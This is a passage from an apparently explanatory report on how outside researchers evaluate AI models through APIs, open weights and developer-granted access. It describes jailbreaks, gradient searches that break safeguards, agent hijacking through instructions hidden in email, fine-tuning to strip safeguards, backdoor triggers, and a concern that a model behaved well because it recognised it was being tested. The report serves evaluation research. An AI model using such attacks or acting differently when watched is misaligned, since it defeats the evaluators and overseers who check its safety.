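The calculation assumes that the queries are independent, which real test prompts rarely are. She might write 30 question templates and fill each with 100 pairs of products. If the model handles all the variants of a template in the same way, she has in effect run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is almost 10%. The effective number of tests is probably somewhere between 30 and 3,000. A standard correction divides the number of queries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 100 variants and a correlation of 0.1, her 3,000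 queries are equivalent to about 275 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 1.1%, eleven times the bound for 3,000 independent queries.

Her prompts also need to resemble what people ask, because the bound applies only to the kind of question she sampled. She may also have missed a phrasing that makes the model fail. An attacker can keep searching for that phrasing and reuse it once it works, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against deliberate misuse.

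Scoring errors loosen the bound further. If her scorer misses a third of dangerous answers, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 4.5/*n*.

### Detecting an unannounced change

Hosts often change a service without changing its name. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update, which it reversed within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

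The simplest way to detect a change is to send the same prompts at two different times and compare the answers. Suppose the service refused 10% of the researcher's questions in June and she wants to be able to detect a rise to 12%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the power). The standard values for these choices are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of queries she needs for each version is:

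*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

Detecting a rise to 20% would take only about 200 queries per version, while detecting a rise to 11% would take nearly 15,000. Someone who runs the test every week at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms a year, even if nothing changes.

#### Using token probabilities

More detailed outputs make changes much cheaper to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. The method sends the letter "x", requests one token and records the log probabilities of the leading candidates. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages between two sets of repeated queries. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance,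 it shuffles the responses between the sets many times and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the original one.

Monitoring one endpoint (a model offered by a particular host) every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices. Two existing methods would cost $146 and $332.

Researchers queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which shows that published weights don't guarantee a stable hosted service. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record of real changes to compare with, so they flagged only large shifts that stood out from an endpoint's usual variation and may have missed smaller ones.

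xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. Hosts can also block the short queries it uses. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API.

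#### Using only the returned text

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. They looked for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the weights can make one token clearly more likely, and the model then gives that token every time.

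For each endpoint, the researchers tried to find five such prompts and sampled each 50 times as a reference. They then sampled each prompt three times a day. Three samples from a single tied prompt will all match by chance a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening for all five prompts at once is only about 1 in 1,000.

Over 23 days, one study found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. Together AI, the host of one affected endpoint, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other seven changes lack such direct confirmation.

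Neither method identifies what changed. New hardware or software can alter the outputs, as can new weights, so a detected change in outputs is best treated as a reason to repeat the more expensive safety tests.

#### Using the provider's own labels

Providers could make outside testing easier by labelling each version reliably. OpenAI's API has a field called system_fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of it across six model names over two months. They concluded that no endpoint was stable enough for the field to identify a fixed system, even when they requested a dated snapshot.

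The fingerprint results are better evidence that the labels are unstable than that the model's behaviour changed, because a new configuration doesn't necessarily produce a large change in the model's first token. The results are therefore consistent with the log-probability study, which measured something different and detected no changes at OpenAI.

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a public link between the model being served and the safety tests its developer had published. All nine providers in their sample offered dated or versioned names, and seven published safety measurements. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that an API response came from the version those measurements covered. One person did the scoring, but a co-author checked the evidence, and the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. An outside researcher who detects no change during her own test therefore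 still can't prove that she tested the same model as the developer did.

### Checking which model answers

A host that isn't the developer can also supply a different model from the one it advertises. To save money, it might use a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't offer it. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a fingerprinting method that compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the check, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

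The differences were large enough to change research findings. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers. On safety tests, some resellers' endpoints produced less harmful output than the official API, while others scored nearly twice as high as it did for harmfulness. A researcher who tests through a reseller could therefore conclude that the official model is safer or more dangerous than it is.

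Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it, and doesn't show the seller's intentions. They chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14.

Newer tests aim to detect substitution more reliably. *KBF* (2026) presents one that fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge and compares the reseller with the official API. In trials on 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller a meaningful amount of money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. However, by the calculation used above for clean results, 16 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 17%, and a false alarm could damage an honest business.

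A dishonest host could also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares detection methods on cases that include such random mixing and hosts that try to evade benchmark tests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the further problem that honest hosts use different temperatures and hidden instructions. These settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas partial substitution adds individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model, so the test looks for those.

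All these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own machine, which for outsiders generally means an open-weight model. For an API-only model, the reference is the developer's own service. Outsiders can use it to check a reseller, but if the developer changes the model, they can compare new outputs only with those they saved earlier. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that could prove which model produced an answer, but hosts would have to adopt it.

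### Obstacles in practice

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed problems that evaluators face when testing models, drawing partly on their own experience. One was "crushingly low rate limits" on the number of requests. At 100 requests an hour, the two samples of 3,800 requests each needed to detect a small rise in refusals would take more than three days to collect. Developers also sometimes update a model during a test, which can invalidate the earlier results. Some faults in an API appear only after a test has run for hours.

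The same list includes providers that switch to quantized or weaker models without notice when their servers are overloaded. It doesn't include the providers' names or how often this happens. At least one developer, Anthropic, denies doing it. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published after complaints about Claude in August and September 2025, the company said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and blamed three infrastructure bugs. According to one study of API changes, the problems affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Tests run during those weeks would have been unreliable whatever the cause.

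Charnock and colleagues explain that a model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal or a poor effort from a real limit on its abilities. When an API hides that reasoning, evaluators may not be able to tell whether a wrong answer to a chemistry question reflects missing knowledge or a deliberate failure to give the answer. Hidden reasoning can also interfere with change detection. The test based on tied prompts failed on two endpoints because the host didn't return the reasoning, which contained the first token the model generated.

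Other researchers can't repeat a test once the developer retires the model. The measurements for *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* ended on 11 June 2026. The first of its fifteen models became unavailable five days later, and ten were gone by 17 August. The paper recommends dating every measurement and keeping the raw outputs as the main record. Others can then check the scoring, but they can't run new tests on a retired model.

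Researchers may also have to finish their tests before a model is retired. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat an earlier study with 394 programming tasks, four kinds of feedback and two models. This took more than 3,000 requests, and the researchers had to finish those for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic's deprecation date. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude Fable 5.2 available until at least November 2027, which gives researchers about a year from its release to test it and repeat each other's work.

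### Terms of use and a legal safe harbour

Researchers also risk breaking a provider's rules. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that either restrict benchmarking outright or ban certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside evaluation. The bans on competitive uses don't clearly forbid a university safety test, but a cautious researcher might avoid it anyway, especially if her other work depends on the same account.

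Testing safeguards is even harder to reconcile with the rules. To find out whether a service blocks harmful requests, a researcher has to send some, and the developer may be unable to tell her apart from an attacker. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some security research requires violating the terms of use. They recommend that governments and developers create safe harbours, which would protect people from penalties for research and auditing done in good faith. Auditors would have to follow established good practice. Brundage and colleagues also want to ensure that someone remains liable for real harm.

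Abraham and Bucknall propose a regulatory safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest. This would help researchers measure how often a service gives dangerous advice. It might not cover deliberate attempts to get around the service's filters, which go beyond ordinary benchmarking. The wider proposal from Brundage and colleagues suits that work better, but students and unaffiliated researchers could find its conditions hard to meet.

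A promise not to sue a researcher would be of limited use if the developer could still close her account halfway through the test. A safe harbour for existing customers wouldn't help researchers in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. Most researchers whose papers used shadow APIs work in places such as China, where some developers restrict access. They would still have to rely on resellers or test a different model.

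## What outsiders can test when the weights are public

Anyone with enough storage can download an open-weight model, including researchers in countries where closed developers sell no access. The developer can't limit their requests or close their accounts halfway through a test. They can also record and alter any of the model's internal computations as it answers a question, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

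### A version that stays the same

Suppose the researcher with 3,000 questions about household chemicals downloads Kimi K3. She can compute a hash of the files, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the files changes, and publish it with her results. Years later, another group can confirm that it has the same weights and repeat her test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists this stability among the benefits of open weights. She also sees the model's complete written reasoning, because her own machine generates it.

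Two groups with identical weights can still get different scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model scored 5–10% lower on maths benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The same assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month, gives it 24%. Differences in setup could easily produce a gap of that size, so anyone repeating a test needs the settings as well as the hash of the weights.

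### Measuring and changing internal activity

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later layers use these numbers. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, according to Moonshot AI's model card, and its attention components work with lists of 7,168 numbers. Someone who runs the model can save and study these lists.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Through an API, she can only compare answers to conservative and liberal users, and she may never ask about the topics on which the model panders. With the weights, she can record the activations while the model reads messages from both groups, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the groups apart:

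*P*(conservative) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** gives each of them a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. She fits **w** and *b* on some of the messages and tests the probe on the rest. If no probe beats chance at any layer, the activations probably don't encode the user's politics, so the model can't adjust its answers to them. Casper and colleagues consider this result stronger evidence than a set of even-handed answers.

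A simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. A probe that works doesn't prove much either, because the model may hold information that it never uses. To find out, the auditor can keep the prompt the same and change the activations while the model runs:

**h**′ = **h** + α**w**

If the answers become more conservative as she increases α, and a random list of numbers of the same size doesn't have this effect, the model probably uses what the probe found.

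The weights also let her compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each number would affect the output. To look for failures, she chooses an output that the model should never produce, uses gradients to find changes to the prompt that might make it more likely, tries the most promising ones and repeats. These searches often produce text that looks like nonsense and that a human tester would rarely think to try. She can also search for changes to the activations, which is easier because activations can change by any small amount, while text changes a whole token at a time. If a model withstands attacks on its activations, she has better grounds for confidence in it than if it had only withstood difficult prompts.

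### Training the model further

Prompting alone can underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of hard chemistry questions. A tester then trains it on 200 other questions with their answers and repeats the test, and the score rises to 60%. The 200 examples are unlikely to contain the knowledge for so many different questions, so the model probably had most of it already and needed to learn the format or to stop declining to answer. The tester can check this by giving the same training to a model known to lack the knowledge. The 60% is still a lower limit, since someone with better training data might reach 80%.

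People can use further training to remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. A test of the original model doesn't cover those versions, so testers also need to find out how a model behaves after hostile changes.

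The 2026 paper cites several studies of this kind of tampering that used fine-tuning APIs. Outsiders can therefore do some of this work without the weights, but the developer decides which models they can fine-tune and can refuse their training data.

### Whether a rigorous audit needs white-box access

Casper and colleagues' main argument against black-box audits, in their 2024 paper, is that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Auditors can find a failure by querying the model, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a failure doesn't exist. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because a language model's account of its reasoning often doesn't match the process that produced the answer.

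Companies have an interest in this dispute. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, it claimed that input/output auditing and similar methods would always be better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. As of early 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box. Much of the case for white-box audits therefore relied on research with smaller or older models.

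Later tests show that prompting can uncover serious faults without gradients. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the US models tested.

Prompt tests that find no problem are weaker evidence than tests that find one. CAISI tried 31 public attacks meant to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, for instance through malicious instructions hidden in an email, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. Its perfect score against the public attacks was therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a more persistent attacker.

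The hardest case is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If a trigger consists of three tokens from Kimi K3's vocabulary of about 160,000, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers, and trying them all at a million queries a day would take 11 million years. White-box methods give testers more information than blind guessing, but researchers still can't fully interpret a large model, so even a careful internal examination that finds no backdoor doesn't prove there isn't one.

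The 2024 argument is strongest for audits meant to rule out a fault, because prompts are often enough to show that a fault exists.

### Safety research on published weights

The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier, according to Casper and colleagues in the 2026 paper. Some of the research by UK AISI's Model Transparency team also requires weights.

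In a group of 2025 studies, researchers tested whether removing dangerous material from a model's training data makes the model permanently safer. They compared models trained with and without the material, then trained them further on what was missing to see how easily the dangerous abilities returned. This further training requires access to the weights or something close to it. Results so far suggest that filtering can reduce a model's knowledge of biological risks and make that knowledge harder to restore. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

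A different study found that filtering didn't work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the outcome may depend on the details of the filter and on the subject it removes. Removing a whole area of science or engineering seems to have a more lasting effect than removing a niche topic or examples of toxic language. For many models, developers haven't published how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to filter it, so researchers who have the weights still can't properly compare the methods.

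### Government tests of released models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models show how much a government can do without a developer's cooperation. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without sending any requests to Z.ai's API. It used the settings that Z.ai publicly recommends, and chose an 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to users. To check its setup, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

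CAISI also ran the weights locally when it tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. None of this required Z.ai's or DeepSeek's permission.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers tests on a self-hosted copy, with three sets of tasks that range from short technical problems to open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

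#### Checking the developer's scores

Running a model locally also keeps test questions secret. A tester who sends private questions to a developer's API gives the developer a chance to see them and train later models on them.

DeepSeek V4 Pro fell further behind US models when the test questions were secret. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The scores alone don't show whether DeepSeek trained its model on material similar to the public tests or simply reported the tests on which it did well.

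CAISI combines the benchmarks with a formula from educational testing. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. By this formula, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

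#### Separating the model from the service

In the September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. CAISI ran the weights itself, without a host's filter, so the behaviour must come from the models. CAISI later measured how often answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, so someone testing only in English could easily have missed most of this behaviour.

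Comparisons of safeguards are harder to interpret. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the closed US models with their developers' filters on and the open-weight models with no added filters. This matches what people get if they host an open-weight model themselves, but it compares complete services with models alone. When CAISI measured capability, it tested the closed models with their filters off, which ordinary customers can't do.

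CAISI also didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards removed, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. Although CAISI had full access to the weights, its published results come from giving the models prompts and tasks. Having the weights let CAISI work independently and in private, but it made little use of the other possibilities that Casper and colleagues describe.

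### The hardware bill

Moonshot's model card confirms that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that it stores its weights in a 4-bit format. At half a byte per parameter, the minimum size is:

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1.4 TB

An accelerator, such as a GPU, often has 80 GB of memory, so 1,400 GB of weights need at least 18 accelerators. The files that Willison downloaded were slightly larger, at 1.56 TB, and need 20. They are larger because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights, and some parts of the model probably use more than 4 bits.

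The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so a laboratory would probably use three servers, with 24 accelerators and 1.92 TB of memory in total. Solaiman and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply a price of about $25,000 per accelerator in early 2025, so 24 would cost about $600,000, not including the servers or electricity.

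Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. It has 896 specialised parts, called experts, and selects 16 of them each time. This greatly reduces calculation but hardly reduces the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts.

Further training can cost far more. A common method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and a record of recent changes. Kimi K3 would need 44.8 TB, or 560 accelerators, which would cost $14 million at the same price per accelerator. Researchers can instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which takes much closer to the memory needed to run the model. However, the more expensive method might still bring out a dangerous ability that this cheaper one does not.

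Testing behaviour costs much less, because a researcher can pay a host per token. UK AISI estimates that one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack, using 100 million tokens, costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same attempt costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But a researcher who uses a host can't see the model's internal activity and again has to trust that the host is running the right version.

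The choice of host can affect results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 test by the Israeli firm A Security, which had trouble with the first host it used for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and had to restrict its requests to another. A university without 20 accelerators may also have to rely on an outside host, even though the model it wants to study is free to download.

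### What the weights leave out

Weights contain no readable record of the training data, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's description, which they have few ways to check. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek states that it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books without adding synthetic data, but acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The House Homeland Security Committee went further, finding that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from US models.

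Having DeepSeek's weights doesn't settle whether the company deliberately collected OpenAI's answers to train its model. A model trained on web pages that happened to contain those answers could closely resemble one whose developer had collected them on purpose. Investigators would need training data or internal records from DeepSeek, or evidence from OpenAI about who had been collecting answers through its service.

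Outsiders also can't learn from the weights which dangers the company tested for, what it found, why it considered the model safe to release, or how people use the model after release.

Most people use a hosted product rather than a downloaded model. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own APIs might give different results, particularly for security and safeguards. A hosted product may have filters that make it safer than the bare model, and tools that make it more capable. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scores 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Researchers can add their own tools, but they can't be sure their system matches Moonshot's.

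### What fully open release adds

If one of Ai2's fully open OLMo models gives the dangerous advice to mix two weedkillers, a researcher can search its training data for the two products. If she finds a gardening forum where people recommend mixing them, she can train two small models on the same data, except that one set leaves out the forum, and see whether both give the bad advice. With open weights alone, she could study how the model produces the answer but could only guess where it learned it.

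Searching the training data can also show whether a high benchmark score is genuine. If the benchmark's questions appear there, the model may have memorised the answers. CAISI built private tests partly because it couldn't check this for the Chinese models.

Public training data lets outsiders find problems that nobody was looking for. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that uncovered hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. Access to a model's weights wouldn't have been enough for these audits.

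Even with complete training data, an auditor searching for one dangerous document may find nothing, because models can sometimes piece together dangerous knowledge from facts scattered across many harmless documents. The auditor would also need internal documents or interviews with staff to learn which warnings the developer ignored, because the training code shows only what the developer did.

OLMo is also much easier to run than the largest open-weight models. The 32-billion-parameter version takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which just fits on one 80 GB accelerator. A small university group can therefore examine its weights and data together.

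### How far the findings carry over to closed models

Findings on open-weight models are more likely to apply to closed ones if the gap in capability between them is small. UK AISI and CAISI measure this gap much as Raschka did, by matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. Even for a single model, the measured gap depends heavily on which tests they use.

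| Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by DeepSeek | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subject areas | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
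| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI concludes that the lag in cyber capability is now 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It cautions that it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a similar range of 4 to 8 months, based on other organisations' data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues use an older range of 6 to 12 months, from work by Epoch AI and Stanford. Raschka's measurement of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 is shorter than all of these estimates except DeepSeek's own.

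CAISI's figures compare Chinese models with US models, not open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons gave similar results when the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed models were American. They could diverge now that the US companies Amazon and Meta publish weights too.

On some tasks, open-weight models may not lag behind closed ones. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities planted in websites and beat five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, the best of which found 86%. But each test site had only 14 vulnerabilities, so the result was 13 against 12, and A Security didn't test any Anthropic models.

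A six-month lag suggests that researchers can use open-weight models to study most of what closed models could do half a year earlier. The study may take another six months, and closed models will have improved by then. A lag measured in months can also hide the fact that open-weight models lack some capabilities entirely. The most capable US models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks on average, while Kimi K3 didn't do so in any. Researchers can't learn how a model carries out such attacks by examining one that can't do them.

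Some weaknesses found in open models also exist in closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient searches on open models. Researchers found text that broke an open model's safeguards, then used it successfully on the closed models. The closed models must have shared at least part of the weakness, despite their different developers and private training data.

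Failure rates are much less likely to carry over, since they differ widely even among open-weight models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on leading US models. The following year, GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack CAISI tried. The tests weren't identical, but the contrast suggests that each developer's training choices have a large effect. A failure rate measured on GLM-5.2 therefore can't be assumed to apply to Claude.

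Methods developed on open-weight models probably carry over to closed models better than measurements do. If a probe detects a hidden behaviour in open-weight models from several developers, it's worth trying on a closed model. But this requires access to the closed model's activations, which only its developer can provide.

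## Access that developers grant to chosen evaluators

Developers of closed models give a few outside evaluators more access than customers get, often before release. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

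The companies also work with evaluators outside government. METR, a Californian nonprofit, tests frontier models, and Apollo Research studies whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said both had tested its o3 model before release. The testers received early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates this practice back to GPT-4.

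If evaluators find a serious problem before release, the developer can still delay the model or add safeguards. Special access can also remove some of the uncertainty in API testing. For instance, an evaluator who can switch off the service's filters knows whether a refusal came from the model.

### Model access, information and time

A developer may invite an outside researcher to test its next model. Charnock and colleagues divide what she might receive into access to the model, information about it, and time.

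Even black-box access can give an evaluator much more than an ordinary account does. She could query a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, to find out what the model knows about toxic gases. She could also read its full written reasoning. Grey-box access might also let her fine-tune the model on her own examples and see log probabilities, which give more precise estimates from the same number of queries. With white-box access, she could use the probes and gradient searches that researchers already use on open-weight models.

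Information from the developer helps an evaluator choose tests and interpret the results. If the developer tells her which topics it removed from the training data, she can check whether the removal worked. If it shares its own test results, she can investigate any disagreement with hers. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings, but an assurance like that is harder to check than the results themselves.

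Deadlines limit how much evaluators can do with the access a developer grants them. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build special software for the model or repeat tests that failed.

The same paper combines the three aspects into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
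| Model access | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training data, standing instructions, safety measures, statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods, tool and sampling settings | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
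| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL3 suits a model whose release depends on the evaluators' findings. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but acknowledge that people could read the code differently.

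More of one kind of access can't fully make up for a lack of another. Evaluators who can only query a model will struggle to find a backdoor even if they have its entire training dataset, and full access to activations is of little use to a team with only three days to evaluate the model.

#### Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. AL1, the lowest access level, requires 20 business days, so the arrangement did not meet its time requirement.

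Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised them as tests, which was hard to check quickly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts could help evaluators tell whether a model is doing this, though evaluators would also need time to read them.

Longer tests have a drawback for both developers and evaluators, because the developer may keep training the model during the 20 days and the findings may then describe a version that customers never use. A developer could reduce this problem by telling evaluators what changed and letting them repeat a few tests on the final version.

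Access has been better in some other cases. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, the scores those filters produced, and records of known weaknesses. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### How much an audit has to take on trust

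A company can give evaluators deep access to a model without showing them everything important. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. That confidence depends partly on how much the auditors have to rely on the company's word.

At AAL-1, auditors mainly assess a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. Those risks could include a model that the company uses only internally, or poor protection against theft of model weights. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

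AAL-3 and AAL-4 leave fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so even a very good audit today cannot fully rule out deception.

The AL and AAL scales can give quite different results. An evaluator might have AL3 access to a model's internals but still have to trust that customers will get the same model. Another might never query a model and yet learn from internal emails that managers had ignored a warning.

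### METR's assessment of Anthropic

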